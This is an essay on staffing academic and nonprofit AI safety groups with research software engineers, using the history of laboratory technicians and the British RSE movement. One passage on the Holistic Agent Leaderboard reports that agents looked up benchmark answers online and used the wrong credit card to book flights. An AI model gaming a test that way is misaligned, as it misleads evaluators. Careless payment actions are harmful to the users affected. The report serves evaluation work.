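# Research software engineers and scientific technicians as models for staffing AI safety groups

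## Who does the engineering in academic and nonprofit AI safety groups

Research software engineers and scientific technicians build, run and maintain the software and apparatus that research depends on. Older experimental sciences have worked out, with varying success, who employs these people, how to pay them and what career to offer them. AI safety research, which studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, is a younger field facing the same questions. Much of it now consists of experiments on large AI models, and every experiment needs software that someone has to write and maintain.

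Some technical AI safety research happens inside the companies that build AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a good deal happens elsewhere. Here, a "safety group" is a university lab or nonprofit that does this research outside the AI companies. These groups tend to be small. A university lab may consist of a professor, a few postdoctoral researchers and some doctoral students. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, interviewed hiring managers at more than ten organisations in the field and put each organisation at under 50 people.

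### Job titles

A research scientist mainly chooses research questions and interprets results. A research engineer, whether in an AI lab or a safety group, mainly builds and runs experiments and their software. Universities have a related role, the research software engineer (RSE), which combines software engineering with an understanding of research. The title originated in Britain. Technicians are skilled workers who build, run or maintain research equipment, usually without responsibility for the research questions. The principal investigator (PI) leads the group and holds its grants.

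AI safety jobs often combine research and engineering. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, merged its vacancies for research engineers and research scientists into a single application in its March 2026 advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff*. Its staff page lists 25 people under the single heading "Technical Staff". The job in the Center for AI Safety's *Senior Research Engineer* covers a project "from premise to publication", including tooling, and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London* (2026) combines both titles.

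The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, separates the jobs more. Its research unit consists of research scientists, research engineers and delivery staff. AISI's *Software Engineer* describes separate core technology teams that build tools for everyone, run evaluations at scale and host models.

### One evaluation from question to upkeep

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, is a useful example because its team documented its engineering problems as well as its results. It tested agents, which are models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so they can carry out multi-step tasks. The program that connects a model to its tools is called a scaffold. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

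In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) set out to compare nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Earlier work did not allow this comparison because only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the models using the same scaffold.

The team built the test environment first. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week, because benchmarks differ in data format, scoring and the software versions they need, and many come without a standard program for running them. The team wrote a common interface and kept each benchmark's old software separate from the agent's, which cut setup to hours. Agents also need an enclosed space to act in. The team used the researcher's own computer for quick trials, a software container for light isolation, and a rented virtual machine for the full runs.

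Getting reliable access to models was harder than it sounds. Companies offer their models through incompatible interfaces, and the team had to fix bugs in the library it used to translate between them. Some providers also replaced a model without notice and kept the old name, and resellers could serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. A researcher who misses these differences could publish a result about the wrong model.

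Running the tests on a single benchmark one after another could take weeks. Kapoor and colleagues cut that to hours by writing a system from scratch to start, configure and shut down hundreds of virtual machines, which they called "a significant engineering project". In all, they spent about $40,000 on computing for 21,730 runs, or a little under $2 a run, not counting labour.

The runs produced logs of 2.5 billion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Somebody had to store the logs, reconcile the providers' different ways of counting tokens and keep up with changing prices. For four of the benchmarks, the team then used a language model to help search the logs. The search showed that some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the tasks, and others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. It also showed that a bug in one scaffold for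 the airline benchmark had leaked test data to the agent, so the team had to throw out results it had already paid for. Without the log search, the team would have published the effects of that bug as a finding about AI models. The remaining results included the surprising finding that, in most cases, setting a model to reason for longer lowered its accuracy.

Security is a bigger concern for groups that handle confidential models. METR's *Hawk* describes the platform METR built to run its evaluations on cloud machines, and METR's *Architecture* sets out the parts. Each job runs in its own compartment with restricted network access. A broker issues short-lived credentials that open only that job's files, and requests to outside models pass through a proxy. To read a log, staff need permission for the models that appear in it. Other components redact, correct or delete records after a run.

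Releasing and maintaining evaluation software is open-ended work. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team published its logs and built a single command that reruns an evaluation and updates the public ranking. During the project, OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain the leaderboard for two more years and add new benchmarks and models.

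Tests also become less useful as models improve. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, METR described its best-known measure, the length of task that a model can complete, as close to saturation. A replacement was due to run on models over the following 6 to 18 months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities had become harder to measure. That update has eleven named contributors, at least eight of them METR technical staff.

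### Who does each step

The division of labour below is an inference from job advertisements and technical documentation, and individual groups depart from it.

| Step | AI company | University lab | Small nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Research scientists and engineers together | PI, postdocs, students | Research leads and technical staff |
| Test environment | Research engineers, on in-house tools | Postdocs and students, or an RSE if a grant pays for one | Technical staff, often on a shared framework |
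| Model access | Direct, including unreleased models | Public interfaces, set up by whoever needs them | Public interfaces, plus early access by agreement |
| Computing jobs | Infrastructure teams | Postdocs, students or an RSE, on university or rented machines | A platform team if there is one |
| Data and analysis | Research scientists and engineers | Postdocs and students | Technical staff |
| Security | Security teams | University IT, with the lab responsible for its own code | Technical staff |
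| Release and upkeep | The team that owns the tool | Whoever still has a contract | Technical staff |

Imperial College London's *Senior Research Software Engineer (Probabilistic AI Safety)*, from early 2026, combines in one post most of what the university column lists. The engineer joins a mathematics department project on rare but serious failures of language models. The duties range from building the software that queries the models to doing the statistical analysis, using both cloud and university machines. The engineer also makes open-source releases and trains junior colleagues.

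Other labs leave the software to the researchers. The postdoc in the University of Oxford's *Postdoctoral Research Assistant in AI + Security* (2026) runs hands-on experiments in attacking AI agents. Candidates for Oxford's *Research Assistant on AI Safety* (2026) need strong programming skills and the ability to produce publishable research.

METR has enough people to specialise a little. Its evaluation execution staff connect new models to the scaffolds, run them, check the results, draw the graphs and write up the conclusions, while a separate platform team supports the software. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, divides its technical staff into research "pods" and an engineering pod. Its *Head of Engineering (Research)* manages the leads of all the pods, and FAR.AI expected the person it hired to expand the technical team from 15 to 30 full-time equivalents within 12 to 18 months. The job advertisement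 is undated but refers to GPT-5 as a frontier model, so those numbers are probably from 2025. Apollo Research argued in *Apollo is adopting Inspect* that evaluators can all spend less time on infrastructure if they share a software framework.

An AI company has an advantage of scale over academic and nonprofit groups. Anthropic likens AI research to big science and has its staff work as one team on a few large efforts. Its researchers can then reuse a tool that an infrastructure team built for one experiment in many others, whereas a lab with one or two projects has to do all the work of building a tool for those alone.

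### Money, posts and people

A safety group may have no engineer because it lacks the money, because it has the money but no permanent post to offer, or because it has both but can't find anyone suitable. Each problem needs a different remedy.

| Employer | Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | Research assistant, AI safety | £35,681–39,424 |
| University of Oxford | Postdoc, AI security | £39,424–47,779 |
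| Imperial College London | Senior RSE, AI safety | £71,000 |
| Anthropic, London | Research engineer / scientist | £250,000–270,000 |
| Center for AI Safety | Senior research engineer | $170,000–230,000 |
| FAR.AI | *Head of Engineering (Research)* | $200,000–350,000 |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 |

FAR.AI has offered its ordinary research engineers $100,000 to $190,000. In Britain, government pay falls between university and company pay, and AISI pays a software engineer £85,000 to £135,000. Anthropic's minimum salary in London is about three and a half times what Imperial pays a senior engineer.

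The simplest case is a group that can't afford an engineer. On Manifund, a site where donors fund individual projects, an engineer who maintains several open-source research tools asked for about $15,000 to work for one month on shared evaluation software, a sum meant to replace as much of an industry salary as possible. At that rate, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's entire computing bill would pay for less than three months of work. A group without the money needs a funder willing to include an engineer's salary in the grant, or other groups to split the cost with.

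Funding does not guarantee a permanent post, though. Imperial's contract lasts 24 months. Oxford's research assistant post ends on 1 October 2027, less than thirteen months after applications closed. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, pays for the Oxford postdoc until 31 December 2027, and any extension depends on further funding. Posts on much larger grants can also be temporary. The British research council EPSRC is putting £8.5 million into a six-university programme on probabilistic AI (a neighbouring field, not safety), but the job advertised in Lancaster University's *Research Software Engineer* ends with the grant at the end of January 2029.

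Two-year terms are a poor fit for software that needs years of upkeep. An engineer who spends the first year building a system has one year left to maintain it, and then the code passes to whoever remains. An employer able to keep engineers on from one grant to the next would help, whereas a higher salary for the same two years would not solve the problem.

The complaint that there are too few suitable people is not new. In 2021, an Anthropic employee publicly appealed for software engineers because experiments on models like OpenAI's GPT-3 required custom software of hundreds of thousands of lines or more. The employee said that anyone who could write a substantial change to a major machine-learning library should apply. The appeal is poor evidence about safety groups in 2026, because it came from a company and was made before coding agents (AI systems that write, run and change software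 from instructions in ordinary language) became widespread.

METR is the clearest current case. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. On its *Careers* page, METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". When Business Insider interviewed its founder, Beth Barnes, in the summer of 2026, METR had 35 staff. According to a summary on a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), Barnes wanted a team many times larger and said that METR could raise the funds, but there were too few people to hire.

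METR's staff shortage includes engineers, although Barnes was speaking of staff in general. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher in the same article, linked the shortage to unstudied questions about how models reason internally, not to engineering. But in its March advertisement, METR gave priority to people who would run and improve evaluations, and ranked their software engineering skills above research science. For evaluation execution, it requires strong engineering, speed and attention to detail, and lists research taste only as a bonus.

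The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot also had trouble finding candidates. They wanted people who cared about AI risk and could lead work independently from the start, but they did not require years of experience in the field. The shortage was partly due to pay, because their organisations could not match the salaries of large technology companies.

That explanation hardly fits METR, whose president, Chris Painter, told Business Insider that its pay was close to the AI companies' but came without stock. Some people move anyway, including Benton (2026), who announced a move from Anthropic to METR in September in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Painter thought more company staff might follow if governments set up a clear system of regulation.

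## What laboratory technicians contribute and why the record omits them

Many AI safety jobs involve both choosing research questions and building the experiments. Older laboratory sciences more often split this work between a scientist and a technician, who often isn't named on the paper. A safety group without engineers could copy that split, but it would first need to know what technicians add to research and what happens when nobody records their work. The evidence is thin, partly because scientists wrote most of it.

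### Robert Boyle's assistants

Robert Boyle, a wealthy Anglo-Irish aristocrat, did chemical experiments and studied air with a vacuum pump in the second half of the seventeenth century. The historian Steven Shapin's *The Invisible Technician* (1989) describes the other people who worked in his laboratory. Boyle paid operators to work the pump, assistants to tend furnaces and prepare chemicals, and secretaries to take dictation. They often carried out the experiments themselves and wrote down what they saw, sometimes in Boyle's absence, but his publications name few of them.

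Readers nevertheless took the experiments to be Boyle's. Shapin attributed this to the period's ideas about work and trust. A servant took wages to carry out the master's wishes, so the master owned the result. A servant's word was also weak evidence, because people thought that someone who depended on another for a living could not speak freely. They thought a gentleman with a private income had no such reason to lie. Boyle could therefore vouch for results that others had produced, and naming the person at the pump would have added little to a report's credibility.

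*Invisible Technicians, Instrument-makers and Artisans* (2016), a handbook chapter on later historical research, repeats Shapin's slightly mischievous remark that when masters mentioned technicians, it was usually to explain a mistake or an accident. Blaming a careless assistant for a leaking pump, for example, left the master's theory intact. These mentions are a biased sample of technicians' work, since the same people also ran the experiments that succeeded.

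Denis Papin is the exception whose name survives. He was a French physician who had worked on air pumps with the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens before joining Boyle in the 1670s. He brought a pump of his own design, ran a long series of experiments with it and wrote much of the book about them that Boyle published under his own name in the early 1680s. Boyle acknowledged Papin's work in the preface, probably in part because Papin's education and earlier work made him closer to a junior colleague than to a servant.

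John Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston, used Shapin's essay for a radio talk. The talk credits Papin, who died in obscurity, with starting the development of the steam engine. Lienhard concluded that a scientist can delegate only routine work, and that a system of servants fails when it needs new ideas. Papin's years with Boyle are evidence against this, because he contributed new equipment and some of the interpretation as a paid assistant.

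Boyle's household is a narrow base for claims about science in general. Ursula Klein showed in *The Laboratory Challenge* that before the nineteenth century "laboratory" meant a place for chemical operations such as distillation, including artisans' workplaces as well as scientific ones, so plenty of skilled laboratory work went on outside gentlemen's houses. Shapin's case shows that credit can go to the person who vouches for a result instead of the person who produced it, but not how often this happened in later laboratories, where technicians had employment contracts and formal training, and where people's credibility did not depend on their income.

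### What technicians know that scientists do not

Stephen Barley and Beth Bechky's *In the Backrooms of Science* (1994), a field study of science technicians in modern laboratories, is the starting point for most later research on the occupation. Danielle Bovenberg summarises their findings in *Craft Knowledge and the Advancement of Science* (2023), a doctoral thesis that Barley co-supervised.

Barley and Bechky described technicians as managing an "empirical interface", the boundary between physical things and the symbols that scientists reason with. Technicians keep cells, organisms and instruments fit for use, and turn the state of those things into numbers, charts or labels. A flow cytometer, for example, passes cells through a laser beam and measures the light from them. A technician has to align the machine and notice when an odd reading comes from the alignment rather than the cells.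 The scientist can then use the resulting chart to think about biology without worrying about the laser.

Technicians' work requires both textbook principles and experience with particular materials and machines. The technicians in the study could tell "happy" cells from "unhappy" ones, a judgement that drew on experience as well as cell biology. Few of the scientists they worked for could do the same, so the technicians' knowledge was not just a subset of the scientists'. Written procedures left out much of what the technicians knew because it consisted of recognising particular cases.

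An AI evaluation has a comparable boundary, although Barley and Bechky were not writing about software. Someone has to turn a running model's behaviour into a score and notice when a low score reflects a crashed container or a faulty scaffold. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team nearly published a scaffold bug as a result about AI models. On this reading, whoever runs the evaluations has knowledge that the person interpreting the final table needs and may lack.

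Technicians in other fields have acquired such knowledge in different circumstances. Tilli Tansey's *Keeping the Culture Alive* (2008) is about British medical laboratories in the mid-twentieth century, including the National Institute for Medical Research in London, where boys joined from school and learned on the job. Park Doing worked as an operator at Cornell University's synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator that supplies researchers with intense X-rays, and wrote about it in *Velvet Revolution at the Synchrotron* (2009). The operators there believed that handling the equipment had taught them things the scientists did not know. The scientists did not always agree, so the operators' practical knowledge gave them some influence but no settled authority.

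Bovenberg's own research concerns staff who serve many groups at once. She spent several years observing four nanofabrication facilities at American universities, where academic groups, startups and established companies use cleanrooms and semiconductor equipment to make structures thousands of times thinner than a hair. Funders hope that researchers from different fields will meet at these facilities and exchange ideas. Bovenberg argued that the researchers are badly placed to do so. They stay for a limited time, see only the projects that overlap with their own, and have little career incentive to share what they learn about a tool. Some also fear that if they share, a competitor will publish first.

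Each machine has a "tool owner", a staff member who maintains it, repairs it and sets it up for users' projects, often for years. Users struggled to carry a solution from one project to another because they did not know which details had made it work. Tool owners could often trace a problem to its cause in the machine and then apply the same solution to a whole class of projects. When they got a machine to make something new for one user, other users could then make it too. Bovenberg found that this kept decades-old machines useful to new fields of research.

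She called this "working knowledge", a term from the sociologist Douglas Harper's study of Willie, a metalworker in rural New York who repaired cars, stoves and farm machinery. When Willie straightened the bent propeller arms of a silage blower, he also added weld to the lighter arms until the propeller spun without vibrating. He understood both the metal and what the complete machine had to do. Nanofabrication staff similarly had to make sure that a step that improved one part of a user's device did not ruin another.

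Scientists sometimes acknowledge this kind of help. Bovenberg gives the example of Brian Kobilka, who shared the 2012 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on receptors in the cell membrane. His team could not grow crystals large and robust enough for ordinary X-ray analysis, so staff at Argonne National Laboratory modified their equipment to produce very narrow beams. "We couldn't have determined the structure of the receptor without this collaboration," Kobilka said later. His team made the Argonne staff co-authors, which Bovenberg treats as unusual.

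A prize-winning discovery is a favorable example, and Bovenberg's four facilities all had support staff, so she could not compare them with facilities that had none. Her observations explain how support staff can help research, but not how much research would have failed without them.

### Whether invisibility harms technicians

Researchers who study work would call what Boyle's assistants did "invisible labour". *Invisible Labor* (2025), a paper on open-source software, traces the term to unpaid work at home, such as housekeeping. The term then spread to tasks in paid workplaces that employers need but do not formally recognise or reward, such as mentoring colleagues or holding a team together. The paper also distinguishes work that nobody sees from work that people see but undervalue. Irene Pasquetto and a co-author applied the concept to data-intensive science, drawing on fifteen years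 of research in several fields.

The distinction matters for technicians because their colleagues usually know who they are. Technicians are invisible mostly in publications, and this does the most harm to people whose next job depends on publications.

Part of this omission can be measured for software, because a code history records which accounts changed the code. In *Code Contribution and Credit in Science*, Brown, Slaughter and Weber (2025) collected nearly 140,000 research articles and their code on the hosting site GitHub. They trained a model to match authors' names with the names on programmers' accounts, and it was correct in most test cases. In the subset they analysed, 28.6% of articles had at least one code contributor who was not an author.

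Some of the contributors counted in that figure may have fixed only a minor fault, and the matching model will sometimes have missed an author who used an unfamiliar account name, so the figure does not show that more than a quarter of papers unfairly left out an engineer. Brown and colleagues also compared researchers by h-index, the largest number n such that a researcher has n papers with at least n citations each. Researchers who more often contributed code had lower h-indices than colleagues who did not code. The gap remained after allowing for number of publications, field, type of article and usual position in the author list. It could still partly reflect age, since younger researchers may do more of the coding and have had less time to collect citations.

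Even an author list leaves out much of what each person contributed. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) used the source files of 1.6 million papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system in which authors can define their own shorthand commands. By matching patterns in these commands to individuals, the study traced the contributions of 583,817 scientists and argued that teams divide conceptual from technical work, with different people writing different parts of a paper. A technician who built the apparatus but wrote none of the text would be missing even from this much more detailed record.

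Invisibility can also have advantages. Caitlin Wylie studied fossil preparators, who remove rock from fossils and repair broken bone, in *Preparing Dinosaurs* (2021). Preparators have no standard qualification, and scientific papers rarely name them or describe their methods. Wylie found that many of them valued their considerable freedom to choose their own tools and techniques. The omission probably contributes to this freedom, because once a paper has to report a method, scientists and reviewers start to have opinions about it.

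People can also get that freedom while being named on papers. *Flat Teams Drive Scientific Innovation* (2022) used 89,575 scientists' reports of their work on particular papers to distinguish people who led the research from people who supported it. Supporting authors were more productive in flatter teams, where a larger share of the members had leading roles, while leading authors were more productive in hierarchical ones. All of them were authors, so the result applies only indirectly to technicians, but it suggests that a principal investigator and a supporting engineer may want different kinds of team.

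How much invisibility harms a technician depends largely on the job. A preparator with a permanent museum post may lose little by staying off the author list, and gains some independence in choosing methods. An engineer on a 24-month contract in an AI safety lab will soon need another job, and that independence is hard to demonstrate in an application. British universities have tried to improve technicians' standing through a pledge called the Technician Commitment, but the founders of the research software engineering movement preferred not to be called technicians.

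### Measured effects on research output

If technicians are as useful as the field studies suggest, laboratories with more of them should produce more or better research. *Bringing the lab back in* (Conti and Liu, 2015) is the most detailed test of this. It covers 119 principal investigators and 5,694 members of their laboratories in the biology department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) between 1966 and 2000.

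The source was unusually good because it included technicians whether or not they had published anything. Conti and Liu's companion chapter, *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function* (2015), describes it as a yearly report, printed by the department until 2000, that listed the members of every laboratory by job. Conti and Liu matched these lists with each principal investigator's publications. The average laboratory had ten members: five postdocs, three graduate students and two technicians.

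They then looked at each laboratory's total number of papers in each year and its chance of publishing a "breakthrough" paper, which they defined as one in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. Technicians had no observable effect on the total, but they clearly increased the chance of a breakthrough. Postdocs without their own fellowships added to the total but not to the breakthroughs.

*Who to Hire?*, Mike Howie's article for a laboratory supplier's magazine, reports that one more member in an average laboratory was associated with about a quarter of an extra paper a year. An extra postdoc was associated with 0.31 of a paper and an extra graduate student with 0.14, while an extra technician made no difference. One more member of any kind raised the likelihood of a paper in the three leading journals by 8 percent, and technicians contributed about as much as postdocs and students did.

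Technicians added nothing to the total, which is unsurprising because writing papers was not their job. The result for leading journals is harder to interpret. Technicians may make difficult experiments possible, or keep a long project going while students and postdocs come and go. Liu similarly suggested that graduate students might be better placed to work on long, risky projects. Publication in a leading journal is also an imperfect sign of a breakthrough, and these journals may favour the expensive experiments that need technicians.

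Another possibility is that success leads laboratories to hire technicians. A laboratory with an exciting result finds it easier to raise money, and can then hire a technician just before the result appears in *Nature*. A roster that Conti and Liu reproduce from the laboratory of David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, lists 21 postdocs and five technical assistants, when the averages were five and two. Baltimore's success surely helped him raise the money to employ these people, however much they then added to it.

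Early recognition brings a laboratory resources, which lead to more results and then more recognition. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Conti and Liu linked changes in a laboratory's staff to its output, which is more informative than comparing large and small laboratories at a single moment. But it does not rule out the possibility that principal investigators hire when a project already looks promising. A funder could settle whether technicians raise output by assigning them by lottery among equally good applicants. A sudden cut in technical posts, unrelated to research quality, would also be informative. Conti and Liu had neither, and they warned that findings from such an elite department may not extend to ordinary ones.

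A study of a less famous university gives some support for the general idea. *Crossing the hurdle* (Baccini, Barabesi and colleagues, 2013) examined the 2008 to 2010 output of 942 permanent researchers at the University of Siena in Italy, in every subject from law to medicine. Researchers published more in departments with more technical and administrative staff. The balance of senior and junior researchers made no significant difference.

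The same selection problem is worse in the Siena data, which allow comparisons between departments only within a single three-year period and don't show what changed when a department hired someone. The data also group technicians with administrators. Baccini and colleagues found that researchers with administrative duties tended to publish less, so some of the apparent benefit may have come from relief from paperwork rather than from technical help.

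*Organizational Staffing and Productivity in Basic and Applied Research*, an older field study, compared the productivity of research units that added scientists with that of units that added technicians. On average, technicians raised productivity more at first. One explanation is that a technician can start on work that is already waiting, whereas a new scientist needs time to develop a project. This advantage was smaller in more applied research, and the comparison covers only the period just after hiring.

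Evidence from business is more recent and uses much larger samples, but it is less direct, because it measures firms' productivity rather than the quality of a laboratory's findings. ITIF (2023), an American think tank on technology policy, summarised research on French firms, which found that engineers and other technical workers raised a firm's productivity by 4 to 5 percent. Engineers had a larger effect than technicians. The research attempted to separate cause from correlation.

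The MIT result is a reason to be careful about what to count, although none of these numbers measures how much an engineer would add to a safety group. A group that judged an engineer by the number of extra papers in the first year could conclude that the post was worthless and miss a contribution to the one or two projects that mattered most. Conti and Liu also warned that measuring a laboratory by its author lists can seriously misstate its resources, because the lists leave out people who did much of the work.

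### What a group loses when it keeps no record

Of what technicians contribute, know-how is the easiest to lose. Bovenberg's tool owners remembered a machine's repair history and what earlier users had made with it. A former staff member at one of her facilities compared the work to building a house: the architect's plans survive, but they do not show how the carpenters put it together. A facility with enough staff is more likely to be able to explain how the work was done. Managers who do not know that this knowledge exists have no reason to arrange a handover before someone leaves.

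American biomedical laboratories are especially vulnerable to losing knowledge when people leave, because they rely heavily on graduate students and postdocs who expect to move on. The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology argued that this dependence may be causing serious inefficiencies. It urged the National Academy of Sciences to compare ways of staffing laboratories, including wider use of permanent staff scientists. A university AI safety lab may likewise lose the reasons for odd settings in its evaluation code when the student who maintained the code leaves.

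Errors also become harder to trace when the record omits technicians. If a fossil preparator removes too much rock, or fills a gap in the wrong shape, a scientist may later measure the mistake as though it were bone. If nobody recorded who prepared the fossil or how, the scientist can't go back and ask. It is unclear how often this causes a false result. In software, a code repository records who made each change, but it doesn't automatically record decisions made outside the code, such as which failed runs to discard or which company's copy of a model to use. A safety group would most need to write down those decisions and who made them.

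Budgets are the third record that omits technicians' work. A Gatsby Foundation report on technicians in British universities found no studies of their skills and training in either academic research or government documents. Recent policy papers on science and innovation had also neglected skilled laboratory technicians. An administrator planning a laboratory from those papers would have found little about how many technicians it needed or how to train them.

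AI evaluation has a similar gap. "Holistic Agent Leaderboard" reports a total that is reasonable as a computing bill but leaves out the cost of the engineers, so it understates what a similar project would cost a new safety group.

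## How British universities created the job of research software engineer

Programmers have worked in British universities for as long as researchers have used computers, but unlike technicians, they had no common job title until 2012. In March of that year, the Software Sustainability Institute, a publicly funded organisation that helps researchers improve their software, held a workshop at Queen's College, Oxford. Eight participants discussed why universities offered software developers no career. According to Simon Hettrick's *A not-so-brief history of Research Software Engineers* (2016), the group saw the lack of a name as a more basic problem than the lack of recognition. They chose the name "research software engineer", which combines the two skills the job requires. Hettrick helped lead the campaign that followed, and most of the written history of the profession comes from people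 who campaigned for it.

Because the job had no common name, programmers could not search for it by title, and principal investigators had no standard title to advertise. In 2014 the institute examined 10,000 academic job advertisements and found about 400 for software work, with almost 200 different titles. *Research Software Engineers* (Brett, Croucher and colleagues, 2017) later estimated that 4 to 7 percent of advertised British research jobs required software development, which could mean as many as 14,000 posts nationally. The true number may be lower, because short contracts have to be filled more often and are therefore probably overcounted in advertisements.

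### The founders' argument

Later in 2012, five of the eight, including Baxter and Chue Hong, published their case in *The Research Software Engineer*. They described research code as fragile and seldom usable after the project that paid for it ended. They thought no laboratory would admit someone who treated its instruments as casually as many researchers treated their code.

They put much of the blame on careers and funding. Universities promoted people for journal papers, so developers employed as postdocs could not advance by writing good software, and many of the talented ones left. The research councils, which distribute public research money in Britain, had no policy on paying for software, so applicants disguised the cost of development in their proposals. When a grant ended, the developer moved to another project and took their knowledge of the code with them. A principal investigator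 who wanted to maintain the software had to win another grant for the same research.

Baxter and colleagues claimed that attempts to hire outside programmers on contract "typically fail" because even talented programmers lacked research experience and did not appreciate how differently universities and businesses work. They gave no cases or failure rates. Brett and colleagues later argued that researchers change their questions as they learn, so the problem has often changed by the time a programmer has built software to a written specification. They added that researchers have no training in writing specifications. An outside contractor would have had similar trouble with the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose requirements changed during the project.

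The founders wanted engineers who could work as partners in the research. Candidates were bound to be few, because the founders estimated that training such an engineer took at least a decade. The training typically included a doctorate, a postdoc and an equally demanding education in software, often partly in a company.

Baxter and colleagues made three recommendations:

- The Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national exercise that grades universities' research, should give its panels clear guidance to treat software as a "first class" research output.
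- Universities and funding panels should recognise the new role in grant proposals and provide a career path for the people in it.
- Every researcher should learn the basics of good software engineering.

The REF already allowed credit for software as part of a project's wider impact, but how much it counted depended on the panel. The campaign came to focus mainly on grant proposals and careers.

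### From a campaign to a profession

The Software Sustainability Institute had expected to spend much of its effort on repairing researchers' code. In January 2013 it set up a policy team under Hettrick, whose first campaign was for research software engineers. Late that year, 56 people who already called themselves research software engineers attended a workshop in Oxford. They voted unanimously for an association to represent them, and about 50 people joined in its first week. Hettrick was shocked by how many members had thought they were the only person doing this kind of work.

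In June 2014 Ashley Towers, a developer the campaigners had never met, announced on Twitter that "Research Software Engineer" was now an official job title, which someone had obtained through a university's personnel procedures. The association elected its first committee at its first annual meeting, and by August 2016 it had 633 members.

Research software engineers needed salaries as well as recognition. In 2015 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) offered three fellowships, each of which paid for a fellow and one member of staff for five years. EPSRC intended this to be enough support for the fellow to start a research software group, a shared pool of engineers that researchers hire when they need one. It received 211 applications and found the money to award seven fellowships instead of three. It also funded a network that employed the community's first permanent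 member of staff and provided seed money for a conference.

For the conference in Manchester in September 2016, Hettrick had to approve a venue that could have used up three years of that seed money. Within a month, more people had asked to attend than the venue could hold, and companies including Microsoft and Intel sponsored the event. It attracted 202 people from 14 countries and prompted similar movements abroad, according to the Society of Research Software Engineering's *History*. The society's *A brief history of the RSE movement* dates the German association to 2016, the Dutch to 2017, and the Nordic and American ones to 2018. Belgium, Australia and New Zealand followed in 2019.

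In March 2019 the British association became a charity, the Society of Research Software Engineering, and began charging for membership that September. Its *Trustees' Annual Report* (2026) reports 755 paid members in June 2026, up from 713 a year earlier, at £20 a year. The society's Slack channel had 7,848 members, of whom just over 1,000 were active.

These totals are a poor guide to the size of the profession. The old association had 735 members in late 2016, when membership was free. *Research Software Engineering in 2030* (Katz and Hettrick, 2023) reports about 700 paying members in August 2023, so the paid membership has grown slowly while the online community has grown quickly. The paper's count of employers is more informative. At least 40 British universities had formal groups of research software engineers by then, and University College London (UCL) had founded the first only in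 2012.

The Software Sustainability Institute became the Institute for Research Software on 1 September 2026, as Aragon and Barclay (2026) announced in *Introducing the Institute for Research Software*. In August, Aragon, Chue Hong and colleagues (2026) had explained in *A new identity for the Software Sustainability Institute* that people could take "sustainability" to mean only software upkeep, or even environmental policy. They also wrote that research software engineering had "emerged as a profession".

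### Objections to the new role

Some academics saw no need for the new role, because universities had managed without it for centuries. Brett and colleagues could point to a survey of 15 research universities, in which 92 percent of researchers used research software and 67 percent called it fundamental to their work. Others thought the problem was too big to solve, because researchers, funders and every university's finance and personnel departments would have to change. Hettrick replied that he would be happy with each partial improvement, and the campaign did proceed step by step.

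A third group argued that universities should train programmers for the national economy and not try to keep them. Hettrick agreed that universities should train them, but saw no reason why they could not keep those who wanted a career in research. He conceded that industry would always pay more, but argued that people choose academic work because they enjoy finding out how the world works. He also hoped that engineers would move both ways between universities and industry, bringing good ideas with them.

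His reply is reasonable for people who can afford the difference in pay. In 2017, according to Brett and colleagues, most research software engineers earned £30,000 to £34,000, while the average British software developer in industry earned £53,000. The pay gap between Anthropic and Imperial College is far larger, so in AI safety, interest in the work has to make up for much more lost pay.

Other critics proposed fitting software specialists into an existing career. University IT departments already had one, but Brett and colleagues objected that grouping software specialists with IT staff because both use computers was like grouping surgeons with chefs because both use knives. Universities had also centralised the IT career, so personnel rules prevented most researchers from hiring into it. Researchers usually hired programmers as postdocs instead. This got the software written, but universities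 then judged the programmers' careers by research they had not done.

### Research software engineers and technicians

Some opponents regarded software developers as technicians and saw no reason to give them a new career. Baxter and colleagues had rejected that comparison from the start, writing that a research software engineer's work "cannot be simplified to that of a technician or a contract programmer" because the role was closer to a researcher's. A research software engineer reads the scientific literature, helps decide what the software should do, writes papers and grant proposals, and is named as an author. Brett and colleagues reported that 70 percent held a doctorate.

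Hettrick called the opponents' attitude snobbery about both technicians and software developers. His reply is slightly inconsistent with the founding paper, which also treated "technician" as the simpler job. That sharp distinction is hard to reconcile with the field studies by Barley and Bechky and by Bovenberg, in which technical staff had knowledge that the researchers lacked. The clearer differences were in status and credit, which the founders hoped to change. They asked funders to value the new role as equivalent to a researcher's, a claim about grade and pay as much as about skill.

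Supporters of technicians kept the word "technician" and tried to raise its standing. *Technician Commitment in Higher Education launched* (Rea, 2017) reports that more than 35 universities and research institutions backed the Technician Commitment on 31 May 2017. The Science Council, a body for scientific professions, led it with support from the Gatsby Foundation. According to the Technician Commitment's *Resources* page, employers agree to make every technician's contribution visible inside and outside the institution, help technicians gain professional registration and awards, publish clear routes to promotion, and make sure that technical skills do not die out.

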